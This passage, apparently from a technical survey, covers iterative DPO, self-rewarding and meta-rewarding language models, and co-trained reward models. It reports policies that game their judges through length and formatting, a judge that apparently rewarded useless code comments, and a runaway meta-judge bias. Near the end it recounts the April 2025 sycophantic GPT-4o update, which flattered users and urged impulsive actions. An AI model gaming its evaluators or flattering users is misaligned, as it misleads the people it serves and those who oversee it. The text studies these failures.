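2. The judge scores the answers. The highest- and lowest-scoring become a pair, unless they are identical.
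3. The new pairs join those from earlier rounds.
4. DPO trains the policy on the whole pool for two epochs, with the supervised model as the reference policy and a KL coefficient of 0.1.

The judge can score 320,000 answers in a round, far more than a small team could pay people to read.

In each round, the team resets the reference policy to the supervised model but continues training from the last policy's weights. Continuing from those weights halved the training time without any loss that the team noticed. It had gone badly in Wolf and colleagues' simulation, but there the reference policy for the KL penalty also changed each round. The fixed reference may have made continuing safe here, though three short rounds of DPO are also a much milder test than thousands of PPO steps with almost no penalty.

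### Benchmark scores and length

Two of the main benchmarks use GPT-4 to compare answers. AlpacaEval 2 has 805 prompts and measures how often a policy beats a version of GPT-4, with a statistical correction for length. Arena-Hard has 500 harder prompts, and the version used here does not correct for length.

| Policy | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised model | 10.2 | 5.6 |
| Offline DPO | 22.5 | 22.4 |
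| Three rounds | 31.3 | 29.1 |
| Three rounds with a length penalty | 38.1 | 22.1 |
| Three rounds with a different judge, UltraRM-13B | 20.7 | 24.3 |

The open recipe's model beat Meta's own assistant of the same size, Llama 3 8B Instruct, which scored 22.9 and 20.6 on the two tests. The paper charts the scores after each round but gives exact numbers only for the final policy.

The loop's lead over offline DPO can't be credited to fresh answers alone, because the offline policy trained for one epoch on Nectar, a different public data set, so its prompts, answers and labels all differed from those in the loop. The judge also matters. In the last row of the table, the loop used UltraRM-13B, which was less accurate on every RewardBench category. It scored lower on AlpacaEval 2 than offline DPO did, so fresh answers didn't make up for the worse judge.

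UltraRM-13B was also more biased towards long answers. Its scores had an average correlation of 0.19 with length, against 0.06 for the team's own judge, and the policy trained with it wrote answers 14% longer. Even the weaker bias had an effect, because the main policy's answers were significantly longer than the supervised model's. The team therefore tried a corrected score,

$$\tilde r(x,y) = \hat r(x,y) - 0.001\,|y|$$

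where $\hat r$ is the judge's score and $|y|$ is the number of characters in the answer. An answer 1,000 characters longer than another must now score a full point higher just to draw level. The penalty cut average length by 42%. The AlpacaEval 2 score rose by almost 7 points and the Arena-Hard score fell by 7, so two tests that both rely on GPT-4 disagreed about whether the shorter answers were an improvement.

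The offline and three-round policies scored within 1.4 points of each other on each of six tests of knowledge, mathematics and coding, and the offline policy was ahead on two. The gains from the loop were mostly in conversation. The team found more detail, bullet points and bold text in the answers, and attributed much of the higher win rate to this formatting. Since GPT-4 also supplied most of the judge's training labels, part of the higher win rate may come from learning to write answers that GPT-4 rates highly.

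### Why a fixed data set limits the policy

Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), an overlapping group of researchers, developed the theory behind the recipe in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*. They assume that people choose between answers according to the Bradley-Terry formula, with a true reward $r^*$ that is a weighted sum of $d$ known features of the prompt and answer, $r^*(x,y) = \theta^* \cdot \phi(x,y)$. They aim to maximise $J(\pi)$, the average true reward minus the usual KL penalty with coefficient $\beta$.

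A comparison reveals something about the weights $\theta^*$ only where the two answers differ. If $z_i$ is the difference between the features of the two answers in comparison $i$, the data set's coverage is the matrix

$$\Sigma = \lambda I + \sum_i z_i z_i^{\top}$$

where $\lambda$ is a small constant. The uncertainty about any new difference $z$ is $\sqrt{z^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}z}$.

In an invented example with two features, length and accuracy, the responses differ by one unit of length alone in 1,000 comparisons and by one unit of accuracy alone in ten. If we ignore $\lambda$, the uncertainty is 0.03 per unit of length and 0.32 per unit of accuracy. Another thousand length comparisons would not change the uncertainty about accuracy, but 30 more accuracy comparisons would halve it.

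Xiong and colleagues first prove a guarantee for learning from a fixed data set. The method is pessimistic, meaning that it lowers the estimated reward wherever uncertainty is high. With high probability, the learned policy falls short of the best one by at most a constant times the uncertainty about the best policy's answers. The data therefore have to cover the kind of answers an excellent policy would write, but not every possible answer. The researchers argue informally that ordinary DPO, which lacks this pessimism, would need comparisons covering all prompts and answers to be sure of reaching the best policy.

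Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model*, express the same limit with a single number. Their coverage coefficient $C$ is the largest ratio of a preference model's squared error on the best policy's answers to its squared error on the data it learned from. The shortfall after $n$ comparisons is at most proportional to $\sqrt{C/n}$, so a data set with a hundred times the coefficient needs a hundred times as many comparisons for the same guarantee.

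For language models, $C$ is probably enormous. Ye and colleagues measured the KL divergence between two of Google's Gemma chat models, with 7 billion and 2 billion parameters, and got 456 nats. So a developer who trains the smaller model on comparisons of the larger one's answers relies on text the smaller model would almost never write.

### The guarantee for repeated rounds

Repeating the loop can extend coverage because each new policy writes answers closer to those of the best one. But a policy that always follows its current best guess may keep producing the same kind of pair. Xiong and colleagues therefore give the two sampling policies different jobs. The main policy $\pi_t^1$ is the best that one can compute from all comparisons so far. The second, which they call the enhancer, explores. It is chosen to make the uncertainty $\Gamma$ about the difference between its answers and the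 main policy's as large as possible, subject to

$$\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_t^2 \,\|\, \pi_t^1) \;\leq\; \Gamma(\pi_t^1, \pi_t^2)$$

The condition stops the enhancer from moving further from the main policy than the expected information justifies. Without it, random strings of characters would score highly as exploration.

The main guarantee holds with high probability. If each round collects $m = d/(\gamma^2\varepsilon^2)$ comparisons and there are about $T = d \log T$ rounds, then in at least one round $t$

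$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_t^1) \;\lesssim\; \varepsilon - \beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi_t^1)\big]$$

where $\pi^*$ is the best policy and $\lesssim$ hides constants. One of the policies is thus within about $\varepsilon$ of the best possible value, and a developer would pick it out with a validation set. Since no policy can beat $\pi^*$, the left-hand side is never negative, so the KL term can't exceed $\varepsilon$ by much either. The chosen policy therefore writes nearly the same answers as the best one, besides earning nearly the same reward.

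The constant $\gamma$ is the slope of the Bradley-Terry curve at the largest reward the theory allows. It is small when one answer can be almost certain to win, and the label on such a pair carries little information. The total number of comparisons grows as $d^2/(\gamma^2\varepsilon^2)$, ignoring logarithmic factors, so halving the permitted error $\varepsilon$ requires four times as many labels but no more rounds.

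This guarantee holds even if the initial data set is poor, but it requires the linear reward, an exact solution to each optimisation problem, an enhancer that really maximises uncertainty, and fresh labels from the true preferences in every round. A second result allows the reference policy to replace the enhancer if the initial data already cover the best policy well. Xiong and colleagues think such coverage is realistic for companies, since Meta began Llama 2's loop with about 1.5 million public comparisons and added a similar number of its own.

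The theorem is more useful for explaining why exploration helps than for planning a training run. With only 100 features, the formula for $T$ gives about 650 rounds, while the experiments used three.

Ye and colleagues drop the assumption that a true reward exists. When different groups vote, they can collectively prefer answer A to B, B to C, and C to A, and no set of scores can reproduce those choices. The researchers look for a policy that no other policy beats by more than a small margin, after accounting for the KL penalty. This is the Nash equilibrium of a game between two language models. They again prove that pairing a main policy with an exploring one will find such a policy, in a number of rounds that depends on how complex the preferences are.

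### The best and worst of n as exploration

Nobody has an exact formula for the uncertainty of a large neural network, so developers approximate the enhancer. Xiong and colleagues interpret Anthropic's use of several snapshots and Meta's varied temperatures as such approximations. A third option pairs an ordinary answer with the best of $n$, which differs from it but stays within a few nats of the main policy.

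Dong and colleagues paired the best answer with the worst, so both sampling policies are variants of the main one. For normally distributed scores, two random answers differ by 1.13 standard deviations on average, the best and worst of eight by 2.85, and the best and worst of 16 by 3.53. In the linear theory, a large gap in score implies a large gap in features, which adds more to $\Sigma$. Both answers stay close to what the policy writes, as the condition on the enhancer requires.

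An important flaw in the approximation is that it chooses pairs that differ in what the judge already scores, whether or not there is anything left to learn about that difference. In the invented example, suppose the judge's score depended almost entirely on length. The best and worst answers would then differ mainly in length in every round, and few comparisons of accuracy would be added to the original ten. A true enhancer would choose pairs that differed in accuracy.

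### Fresh answers at an equal label budget

Xiong and colleagues also ran a fairer comparison of fresh and fixed data than the one in *RLHF Workflow*. Their policy had 3 billion parameters, and UltraRM-13B supplied the gold reward. Offline DPO used 77,000 comparisons of a supervised model's answers. The loop began with 25,000 of these and collected 52,000 more over three rounds, so both methods used the same number of comparisons.

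| Method | New gold labels during training | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised model | None | 0.27 |
| Offline DPO | None | 2.15 |
| Repeated sampling with a fixed learned judge | None | 2.59 |
| Three rounds with gold labels | 52,000 | 2.67 |

GPT-4 preferred the loop's answer to offline DPO's on 42 of 100 prompts, preferred the offline answer on 13 and rated the rest as ties. The offline policy had the advantage that the team chose its best checkpoint using the gold reward. Length explains little of the final difference. The average length of the loop's answers grew from 161 to 243 and then 263 over the three rounds, while offline DPO's answers averaged 241.

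The third row matters most for a recipe with a fixed judge. The team trained a reward model on the original comparisons and used it to label new answers, with no further labels from the gold model. This gained 0.44 points over offline DPO, compared with 0.52 for the full loop. Most of the benefit therefore came from training on new answers, and fresh gold labels added comparatively little, at least over three rounds with a small model.

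Repeated sampling helps even against a fixed judge because the supervised model rarely produces the answers that the judge scores highest. One can sample from the policy that is optimal under the judge's score by drawing answers from the supervised model and accepting better ones with higher probability. In the team's example, with a reward gap of 1 and $\beta = 0.1$, about one draw in 22,000 is accepted. If the policy moves towards the target in 11 smaller steps, the acceptance rate at each step is about 40%.

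Ye and colleagues also found a large advantage for fresh answers. They used IPO, a variant of DPO that aims for a fixed gap between the two answers' probabilities instead of widening it indefinitely. After three rounds, their 7-billion-parameter policy won 17.7% of AlpacaEval 2 comparisons, against 9.4% for offline IPO and 4.6% for the supervised model. The same preference model labelled the data for both methods, but the iterative method used a tournament to pick the best of four answers, while the offline method compared two random ones. The gain therefore reflects both fresh answers and better selection.

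Dong and colleagues list a dozen papers from 2023 and 2024 in which online versions of DPO and similar methods beat offline ones. Later results are more mixed. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, discussed earlier, found cases in which answers from a more distant source worked better. Jia (2026), in *Bootstrapping LLMs via Preference-Based Policy Optimization*, also found only a small benefit from standard online training. With a Llama 2 model, online DPO averaged 50.8% on five tests of reasoning and knowledge, and offline DPO averaged 49.7%. With a Qwen2 model, the figures were 67.2% and 65.9%, and online PPO's lead over offline PPO was smaller still.

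The offline data in that study may explain the result. They contained answers from models of up to 72 billion parameters, while the policies being trained had 7 billion. A weak policy may never produce the correct solution to a hard problem, but a stronger model might. The tests also measured accuracy rather than conversational style, and in *RLHF Workflow*, too, the loop had hardly any advantage over offline DPO on such tests.

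### Exploration with a cautious reward model

Jia's own method, preference-based policy optimisation (PbPO), was published at AAAI 2026 and adds more deliberate exploration. As in the earlier theory, an enhancer looks for pairs whose features differ in poorly covered directions. Jia calls this step reward-agnostic because it depends only on which differences earlier pairs have covered, not on the current reward model's scores. It therefore avoids the weakness of choosing the best and worst by score.

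The second step deals with uncertainty in the reward model. Many reward models may explain the comparisons almost equally well, and PbPO collects these in a set $\mathcal{R}_k$. It then chooses the new policy by

$$\pi_k = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \min_{r \in \mathcal{R}_k} \big[J(\pi, r) - J(\pi_{k-1}, r)\big]$$

where $J(\pi,r)$ is now the average reward alone. For each possible policy, PbPO finds the plausible reward model under which its lead over the previous policy is smallest. It then picks the policy whose smallest lead is largest. If one plausible reward model favours long answers and another doesn't, simply writing more will earn little.

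In practice, training alternates between the policy, which learns to raise its reward, and a single reward model, which learns to reduce the policy's lead while still fitting the comparisons. Jia proves that, under a linear reward, the total shortfall over $K$ comparisons grows no faster than about $d\sqrt{K}$, so the bound on the average shortfall halves when the number of comparisons quadruples. A matching lower bound shows that no algorithm could do better in general, apart from logarithmic factors and a constant that depends on the range of rewards.

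In the experiments, GPT-4 labelled 32 pairs in each of 300 short rounds, 9,600 in total. The Llama 2 policy's average accuracy rose to 52.7% after 100 rounds, 55.7% after 200 and 57.1% after 300, more than 6 points above online DPO. The Qwen2 policy finished at 71.8%. A version that scores individual tokens did slightly better with both models.

Removing the enhancer lowered the final accuracy, and replacing the cautious second step with ordinary reward-model training lowered it considerably more. Most of PbPO's advantage therefore probably comes from how it uses comparisons rather than how it gathers them. One author obtained these results on models that were already old in 2026, so other teams would need to repeat them to settle how much exploration helps. GPT-4 is a fixed judge in this experiment, but the reward model between it and the policy continues to be trained, unlike the judge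 in *RLHF Workflow*.

### What a fixed judge cannot correct

Besides being cheaper than annotators, a fixed judge applies the same standard in every round, like the gold model in the simulations, and fatigue doesn't affect its comparisons of nearly equal answers. More rounds can bring the policy closer to the judge's preferences by revealing which of the policy's possible answers the judge scores highly.

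Because the judge is fixed, more rounds of training can't bring it closer to people's preferences. For that reason, Xiong and colleagues classify the training as offline, even though the answers are new, and consider it second-best to collecting fresh human labels. The guarantee for repeated rounds still applies in principle, but with the judge's score in place of $r^*$. Extending coverage therefore teaches the policy more about which answers the judge scores highly, including those it scores highly by mistake.

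Even a small mistake can matter a great deal. Let $e(x,y) = \hat r(x,y) - r^*(x,y)$ be the judge's error. By the formula for the optimal policy that DPO uses, the odds of writing answer $y_1$ instead of $y_2$ are wrong by a factor of

$$\exp\!\left(\frac{e(x,y_1) - e(x,y_2)}{\beta}\right)$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, overrating one answer by half a point makes it about 150 times too likely relative to the other. The recipe can exaggerate the difference between answers even more than this formula suggests. In the theory, the lower-scoring answer sometimes wins a comparison, and how often it wins shows how close the two are. In *RLHF Workflow*, the higher-scoring answer always wins, so the DPO loss keeps falling as the policy makes the losing answer ever less likely. Only the small number of training steps limits this effect.

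The judge also became outdated in the usual way, although the RewardBench 2 results suggest that starting it from the same model family as the policy may have helped.

Excess length was easy to detect by counting characters. Dong and colleagues suspected that UltraRM-13B rewarded useless comments in code, which is harder to notice and has no simple penalty. UltraRM-13B was the worse reward model, but training against it produced a lower loss, so a developer choosing by loss would have picked it. The team thought the loss might be lower because UltraRM-13B's preferences were simpler to learn.

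High scores on chat benchmarks weren't a reliable basis for choosing a policy either. Dong and colleagues report that they could reach 44.8 on AlpacaEval 2 and 35.7 on Arena-Hard, well above their published policy's scores, but that accuracy on the academic tests then dropped significantly. They chose which policy to release by having people evaluate answers to randomly selected prompts.

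## Models that rank their own answers

The policy can also rank its own candidates, without a separate judge, so the judge changes whenever the policy does. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) tried this with Meta's Llama 2 70B in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*. They argued that people's abilities may limit a reward model trained on human preferences. But a policy that has learned a falsehood may write it and then score it highly, so it isn't obvious where any improvement would come from.

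### One network as writer and judge

The team began the loop by training the model on 3,200 example answers from Open Assistant, a public collection of human-written conversations, and on 1,630 examples of judging. To make the judging examples, the team had a supervised model score answers that people had already ranked, then kept the evaluations whose scores agreed with the human ranking.

The written rubric adds up to five points, one each for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise. Its format mattered a great deal. With this rubric, the supervised model agreed with people on 65.1% of pairs, but with a prompt that described five levels of quality as multiple choice it agreed on only 26.6%. (Ties probably explain a figure so far below half.)

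Each self-rewarding round had four steps:

1. A fixed Llama 2 chat model writes new prompts.
2. The current policy writes four answers to each prompt.
3. The same policy scores every answer three times, and the team averages the scores.
4. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers form a pair, unless they tie, and DPO trains the policy on the pairs.

| Model | Data added | Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo | Agreement with human rankings | Average answer length (characters) |
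|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Human examples | 9.94% | 78.7% | 1,092 |
| Second | 3,964 self-ranked pairs | 15.38% | 80.4% | 1,552 |
| Third | 6,942 self-ranked pairs | 20.44% | 81.7% | 2,552 |

Yuan and colleagues count three iterations, but the first was ordinary supervised training, so the policy learned from its own rankings only twice. They acknowledge that longer answers may have contributed to the win rates, which were based on GPT-4's judgments and not corrected for length. They also compared answers to 50 prompts themselves, without knowing which model had written each answer, and found the same trend.

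The rise in judging accuracy is more surprising, because the self-ranked pairs contained no examples of judging. The team attributes it to better instruction following, since judging an answer is itself an instruction to follow. But the evidence is thin, because the test set held only 541 scored answers, or very roughly 500 pairs. Each accuracy therefore has a standard error of nearly two points, so part of the three-point rise could be chance.

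The win rate didn't improve in mathematics or logical reasoning, and accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 60.3% to 57.7% over the two self-rewarding rounds. Yuan and colleagues concluded that the method mainly helps a model use knowledge it already has. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) also describes existing self-rewarding methods as weak in mathematics, and proposes that the model judge each step of a solution instead of the whole answer.

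The team also used a model from outside the loop, another company's Claude 2, to compare successive checkpoints and decide when to stop each DPO run. This gave some protection against training too long on bad rankings.

### Training the judge as well

Yuan and colleagues expected the improvement to level off eventually. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) attributes an early plateau to a gap in self-rewarding, which trains the policy to answer but not to judge. The follow-up project, also at Meta, started from Llama 3 8B Instruct and gave the model a third role as a meta-judge, comparing its own judgements.

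In each round, the policy writes seven answers to a prompt and judges each one 11 times. For the answer whose scores vary most, the model then compares the judgements in pairs and decides which applied the rubric more accurately. DPO trains the policy on pairs of answers and pairs of judgements together. To stop answers from growing, the team chose the shortest of the near-top answers as the winner and the longest of the near-bottom ones as the loser. It gave the self-rewarding baseline the same length control:

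| Round | AlpacaEval 2, self-rewarding | AlpacaEval 2, meta-rewarding | Arena-Hard, self-rewarding | Arena-Hard, meta-rewarding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.9 | 27.9 | 23.2 | 25.1 |
| 2 | 30.4 | 32.7 | 26.3 | 27.4 |
| 3 | 34.9 | 35.5 | 28.2 | 27.6 |
| 4 | 35.5 | 39.4 | 27.3 | 29.1 |

Self-rewarding gained almost nothing in its fourth round, while meta-rewarding gained four points on AlpacaEval 2. Answers stayed near 2,000 characters throughout, so length doesn't explain the difference. The Arena-Hard scores have margins of error of about two points either way, which is too wide to distinguish the two methods with confidence.

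The meta-judge quickly became biased. It chose the judgement that gave the higher score 63% of the time in the first round and 98% in the second. When two judgements gave the same score, it chose the one listed first 48% of the time in the first round and 88% in the second, even though the team weighted wins to offset this bias. The judge learned from these choices, and its average score rose from 4.1 to over 4.7 out of 5, leaving little room to distinguish good answers from better ones. The team trained the judge only in the first two rounds and reports that position bias hindered further improvement in the third.

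Here one round of training in a closed loop turned a mild bias towards generous scores into a near-certain one, without evidence that generous judgements were more accurate. Agreement with human rankings rose at first, but the improvement didn't last through the later rounds.

### Mutual-Taught and expectation-maximisation

Shi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models*, returned to a separate reward model and updated it with training data from the policy. Their starting reward model came from the *RLHF Workflow* team, so the experiment shows what can happen when such a reward model is updated instead of kept fixed.

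Mutual-Taught presents its method as an analogue of expectation-maximisation (EM), a standard way to fit a model when part of the data is hidden. Suppose we have the heights of a thousand adults but not their sex, and want to fit one bell curve for men and one for women. With EM, we guess each person's sex from the current curves, refit the curves using those guesses, and repeat. In Mutual-Taught, the hidden quantity is $\pi^*$, the distribution of answers that people would like best. The E-step moves the policy towards $\pi^*$ by ranking five candidate answers per prompt with the current reward model and training the policy with DPO. The M-step refits the reward model with the usual Bradley-Terry loss, on pairs of answers that the policy wrote to the same prompt before and after the E-step.

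The method labels the newer answer as better without asking anyone, which assumes that the update improved the policy. If the update made answers longer but no better, these pairs would teach the reward model to favour length.

The analogy is looser than it looks because Mutual-Taught has no fixed observations of what people like. In ordinary EM, the heights never change, and each cycle fits them at least as well as the last. Shi and colleagues prove that neither step makes matters worse, but their proof assumes most of what one would want to know, namely that the automatic labels are unbiased with respect to $\pi^*$.

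The team uses two filters to guard against bad updates. After each E-step, it keeps the checkpoint whose answers most often outscore the previous policy's on 2,000 prompts, and stops if the best win rate is below 60%. Before the M-step, it discards pairs in which the older answer scores higher by more than one standard deviation. Both filters use scores from the old reward model, so neither can detect that model's confident errors.

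The reward model can still learn something from the pairs. Its mistakes on single answers are partly random, and a policy update averages over about 20,000 prompts, which cancels much of the randomness. The new policy's answers may therefore be better in general even where the reward model scores one slightly lower. The filter keeps pairs with these mild disagreements. Systematic mistakes don't cancel, because they push every update the same way.

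| Method, starting from Llama 3 8B Instruct | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 23.1 | 20.6 |
| Meta-rewarding, three rounds | 37.5 | 27.9 |
| Offline DPO | 44.3 | 33.1 |
| Repeated DPO with a fixed reward model, three rounds | 47.2 | 34.7 |
| Mutual-Taught, two policy updates | 54.1 | 38.4 |

Mutual-Taught beat the fixed reward model although it used only two-thirds of the prompts to train the policy. Its answers were longer, at 2,177 characters against 1,930, which may account for part of its Arena-Hard lead. The team's rerun of meta-rewarding is further evidence that the method plateaus early, with Arena-Hard scores of 27.7, 27.0 and 27.9 over three rounds.

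The reward model's average accuracy on RewardBench also rose, from 84.7% to 87.0%. The whole gain came from reasoning, where accuracy rose from 86.4% to 95.7%, while changes in the other three categories cancelled out. In a better test, the updated reward model also helped a policy it had never trained with, so its improvement was not limited to judging its original policy. After one round of DPO on a Mistral model, the AlpacaEval 2 score was 46.8 with the updated reward model, compared with 42.0 with the original.

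The team mixed the before-and-after pairs with comparisons that the original reward model had labelled, and restarted the reward model from its original weights each time. Without the before-and-after pairs, the policy lost 6.3 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 3.5 on Arena-Hard. The policy lost less when the team left out the original reward model's comparisons, but the reward model became slightly less accurate.

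The gains also did not last. In a longer test, the team split the same policy prompts into four smaller sets, and the AlpacaEval 2 score rose from 34.7 to 41.0 and 44.9, then fell to 40.3. The reward model still rated the fourth policy's answers better than the third's on 57.7% of prompts, so it did not detect the decline. The 60% threshold would have stopped the run in time, but a 50% threshold would not. In the main experiment, accuracy on GSM8K fell from 75.2% to 70.7%, about as much as it had with a fixed reward model.

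### What a closed loop can and cannot learn

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) models the simplest form of self-reward. The score of an answer is the log-probability that the policy already gives it, $r_t(x,y) = \log \pi_t(y \mid x)$. Putting this score into the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, with $\pi_t$ as the reference policy, gives

$$\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_t(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\Big(\frac{\log \pi_t(y \mid x)}{\beta}\Big) = \pi_t(y \mid x)^{\,1 + 1/\beta}$$

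Each round raises every probability to a power above one and rescales them to sum to one, which makes likely answers more likely. With $\beta = 1$ and two possible answers at 60% and 40%, the first rises to 69%, 84% and 96% over three rounds.

Training a policy towards its own likeliest answer helps when that answer is right and hurts when it is wrong. Suppose the likeliest answer is right on 70% of questions, but the policy's answers vary and only half of them are right. Repeated rounds raise its accuracy towards 70%, but on the other 30% of questions it ends up giving the same wrong answer every time it is asked.

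A judge that works from a rubric can do better than this, because recognising a good answer is often easier than writing one. Training on the judge's rankings then improves the policy until it writes about as well as it can judge. That would explain why self-rewarding models improve quickly and then stall. It would also explain the poor results in mathematics, if a model that can't solve a problem usually can't spot the error in a solution either.

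There is a strict limit on what such a loop can add. Let $\theta$ stand for what people want, $S_0$ for everything the developers start with (weights, rubric and prompts), and $W_t$ for the weights after $t$ rounds. If the only later input is random sampling, then

$$I(W_t;\theta) \;\leq\; I(S_0;\theta)$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. The policy may use what it knows far better than before, but it can't find out anything new about people's wishes. An outside ranking, a test result or a fact from a search can raise the limit, because each depends on something other than the model.

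### Two kinds of answer over ten rounds

*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) works out what happens to variety when developers repeatedly retrain a model on selected samples of its own output. The work was motivated by image generators, whose users often pick one of four pictures that may later enter a training set. In each round, the model produces $K$ samples, someone picks one with probabilities given by the Bradley-Terry formula extended to $K$ options, and the next model learns to imitate the picks.

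With $K = 2$ and only two kinds of answer, the mathematics is short. Suppose a policy answers medical questions either confidently or with a caveat, and $p_t$ is the share of confident answers. When the two samples differ, the judge picks the confident one with probability $s$. A confident answer survives if both samples are confident or if it wins a mixed pair:

$$p_{t+1} = p_t^2 + 2p_t(1-p_t)\,s = p_t + (2s-1)\,p_t(1-p_t)$$

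The table starts from an even split and sets $s = 0.75$. In the last column, two-thirds of the training data in every round are human-written answers, half of them confident. (All these numbers are invented.)

| Round | Confident answers, own picks only | Pairs that still differ, own picks only | Confident answers, two-thirds human data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 63% | 47% | 54% |
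| 2 | 74% | 38% | 56% |
| 3 | 84% | 27% | 56% |
| 5 | 95% | 10% | 56% |
| 10 | 99.8% | 0.4% | 56% |

A three-to-one preference becomes near-unanimity within ten rounds, and almost no pairs are left for the judge to decide.

The general result follows the same pattern. Writing $r_*$ for the highest reward available at the start, Ferbach and colleagues prove that

$$\mathbb{E}_{p_{t+1}}\big[e^{r}\big] \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}_{p_t}\big[e^{r}\big] + \frac{K-1}{K}\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}_{p_t}[e^{r}]}{e^{r_*}}$$

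Reward therefore rises fastest when answers differ most in quality, but the process reduces this variation. In the limit, only answers with the highest reward remain. In theory, several equally good kinds of answer can survive, but real training draws finite samples, so chance will tend to eliminate some of them.

The probability of any answer can grow at most $K$-fold per round. With $K = 2$, an excellent answer that appears once in a thousand samples needs at least nine rounds to make up half of the samples. A larger $K$ speeds this up. As $K$ grows without limit, $t$ rounds of picking and imitating have the same effect as one run of RLHF with a KL coefficient of $1/t$, so each further round amounts to weakening the KL penalty.

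Mixing in human data again limits how far the model can move. If the ratio of picked samples to human data is $\lambda$, and $\lambda < 1/(K-1)$, the model never moves more than $-\log(1-\lambda(K-1))$ nats from the human data. For the last column of the table, this limit is 0.69 nats, but the model moves less than 0.01.

But the human data only limit how far the policy moves; they don't correct the judge. The mixture would still stop at 56% even if confident answers really were better. Reversing a mistaken preference requires changing which answers are picked. Suppose the caveat is right, and an outside check that always favours it decides a fraction $f$ of the mixed pairs. Confident answers then win $0.75(1-f)$ of them, which is less than half once $f$ exceeds one-third. If the judge were wrong only 55% of the time, checking a tenth of the pairs would be enough.

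The team tested the theory on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. When the reward was a classifier's probability that a picture showed an aeroplane, the model produced almost only aeroplanes after ten rounds of retraining. In a second test, the reward was the classifier's confidence in whichever class it chose, with no preference for any class. The mix of classes still became steadily more uneven, because the classifier was surer about some classes than others. When two-thirds of the data were real, the classes stayed roughly balanced and the reward still rose before levelling off.

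Later studies relax the assumption of an honest, unchanging judge. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) again found a growing share of aeroplanes on CIFAR-10 under ordinary selection. When an attacker corrupted some of the choices, adding real data pulled the model back towards the real distribution, but a limited amount wasn't enough to defend it. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) lets preferences change along with the model. This is closer to a self-rewarding assistant, whose standard changes in every round because the judge and the policy share weights. The paper reports experiments on CIFAR-10 and on news text from GPT-2. It identifies two risks, drifting preferences and a collapse of diversity, and gives a method for choosing which reference data to mix in and how much.

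These experiments use small models and simple rewards, and language-model developers rarely retrain on only the chosen answers. DPO also learns from the rejected answers and has a KL penalty. An assistant should therefore lose variety more slowly, though a preference can strengthen quickly, as the meta-judge's did when it jumped from 63% to 98%.

### Kimi K2 and signals from checkable tasks

The Chinese company Moonshot AI used both outside checks and self-judging in the reinforcement learning of Kimi K2, a large open-weight model it released in 2025. Programs checked the model's answers to mathematics and competition programming problems. A program cannot check a research report, so for tasks like that the model scored its own work against rubrics.

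According to *Kimi K2*, aakashkumarnain's summary of the technical report, the developers first trained the critic with supervised learning on public and in-house preference data. The critic then ranks the policy's answers by comparing them in pairs, using general rubrics and others that people wrote. During reinforcement learning, the developers keep refining the critic with the policy's latest attempts at checkable tasks.

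Suppose the current policy writes two solutions to an equation and a checker finds that the more polished one is wrong. Training the critic on that result makes it favor polished answers less. The checker's result doesn't depend on the model's own rankings, so the limit on a closed loop no longer applies. Because the error comes from the current policy, the critic also stays up to date without new human rankings.

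This will make the critic better at judging essays only to the extent that the lesson carries over. Math problems can reveal that a critic trusts confident mistakes, but they can't test whether it can judge the tact of a condolence letter. The Mutual-Taught results give some reason for caution, since that reward model gained nine points in reasoning but showed no overall gain across its other categories. K2's benchmark scores reflect its whole training process, so they can't show how much the self-critic contributed.

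*LLaVA-Critic-R1* (2025) provides better evidence that training a model to judge can improve its answers. It trained a vision-language model to decide which of two answers was better, and removed GPT's explanations from the data so that the model had to work out its own reasons. The model became better at answering a wide range of questions as well as at judging. Because the model hadn't produced the preference data itself, the result is stronger evidence that judging and answering share skills than that a model can improve by learning from its own rankings.

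*Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) trains a critic for tasks where checks are expensive or impossible. A separate judge rewards a critique if it identifies a real weakness, the policy acts on it, and the revised answer improves in that respect. This ties the critic's training to the current policy, but the judge's errors still affect the rewards. The survey *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (2026) notes that language-model judges may favour models similar to themselves.

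In *Verify Less, Evolve More* (2026), by contrast, a critic trained in advance and then frozen supplied the only reward. A Qwen policy proposed ideas for machine-learning tasks, and the critic voted up to 16 times on whether each idea would improve the result. No experiments verified the ideas during training, yet with more training the policy's performance generally rose on both tasks the researchers tracked, clustering and graph generation. An accurate critic can evidently support some progress between checks, but a short run on two tasks doesn't show how long a developer could safely wait before the next check.

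## The sycophantic ChatGPT update of April 2025

Fresh human judgements can't correct a fault in a policy if people reward that fault. OpenAI suspects that something like this happened in April 2025, when it added ChatGPT users' reactions to the training reward and released a sycophantic assistant, one that flattered people and agreed with them too readily.

The update changed GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. By Sunday the company could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede every conversation), and on Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

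OpenAI published two accounts of the update. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, dated 29 April 2025, attributed the sycophancy to too much attention to short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* followed on 2 May with more about the training. It reported that, besides flattering users, the model validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

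### What changed in training

During reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores each answer with several reward signals, including ones for correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer. The relative weights of these signals shape what the policy learns.

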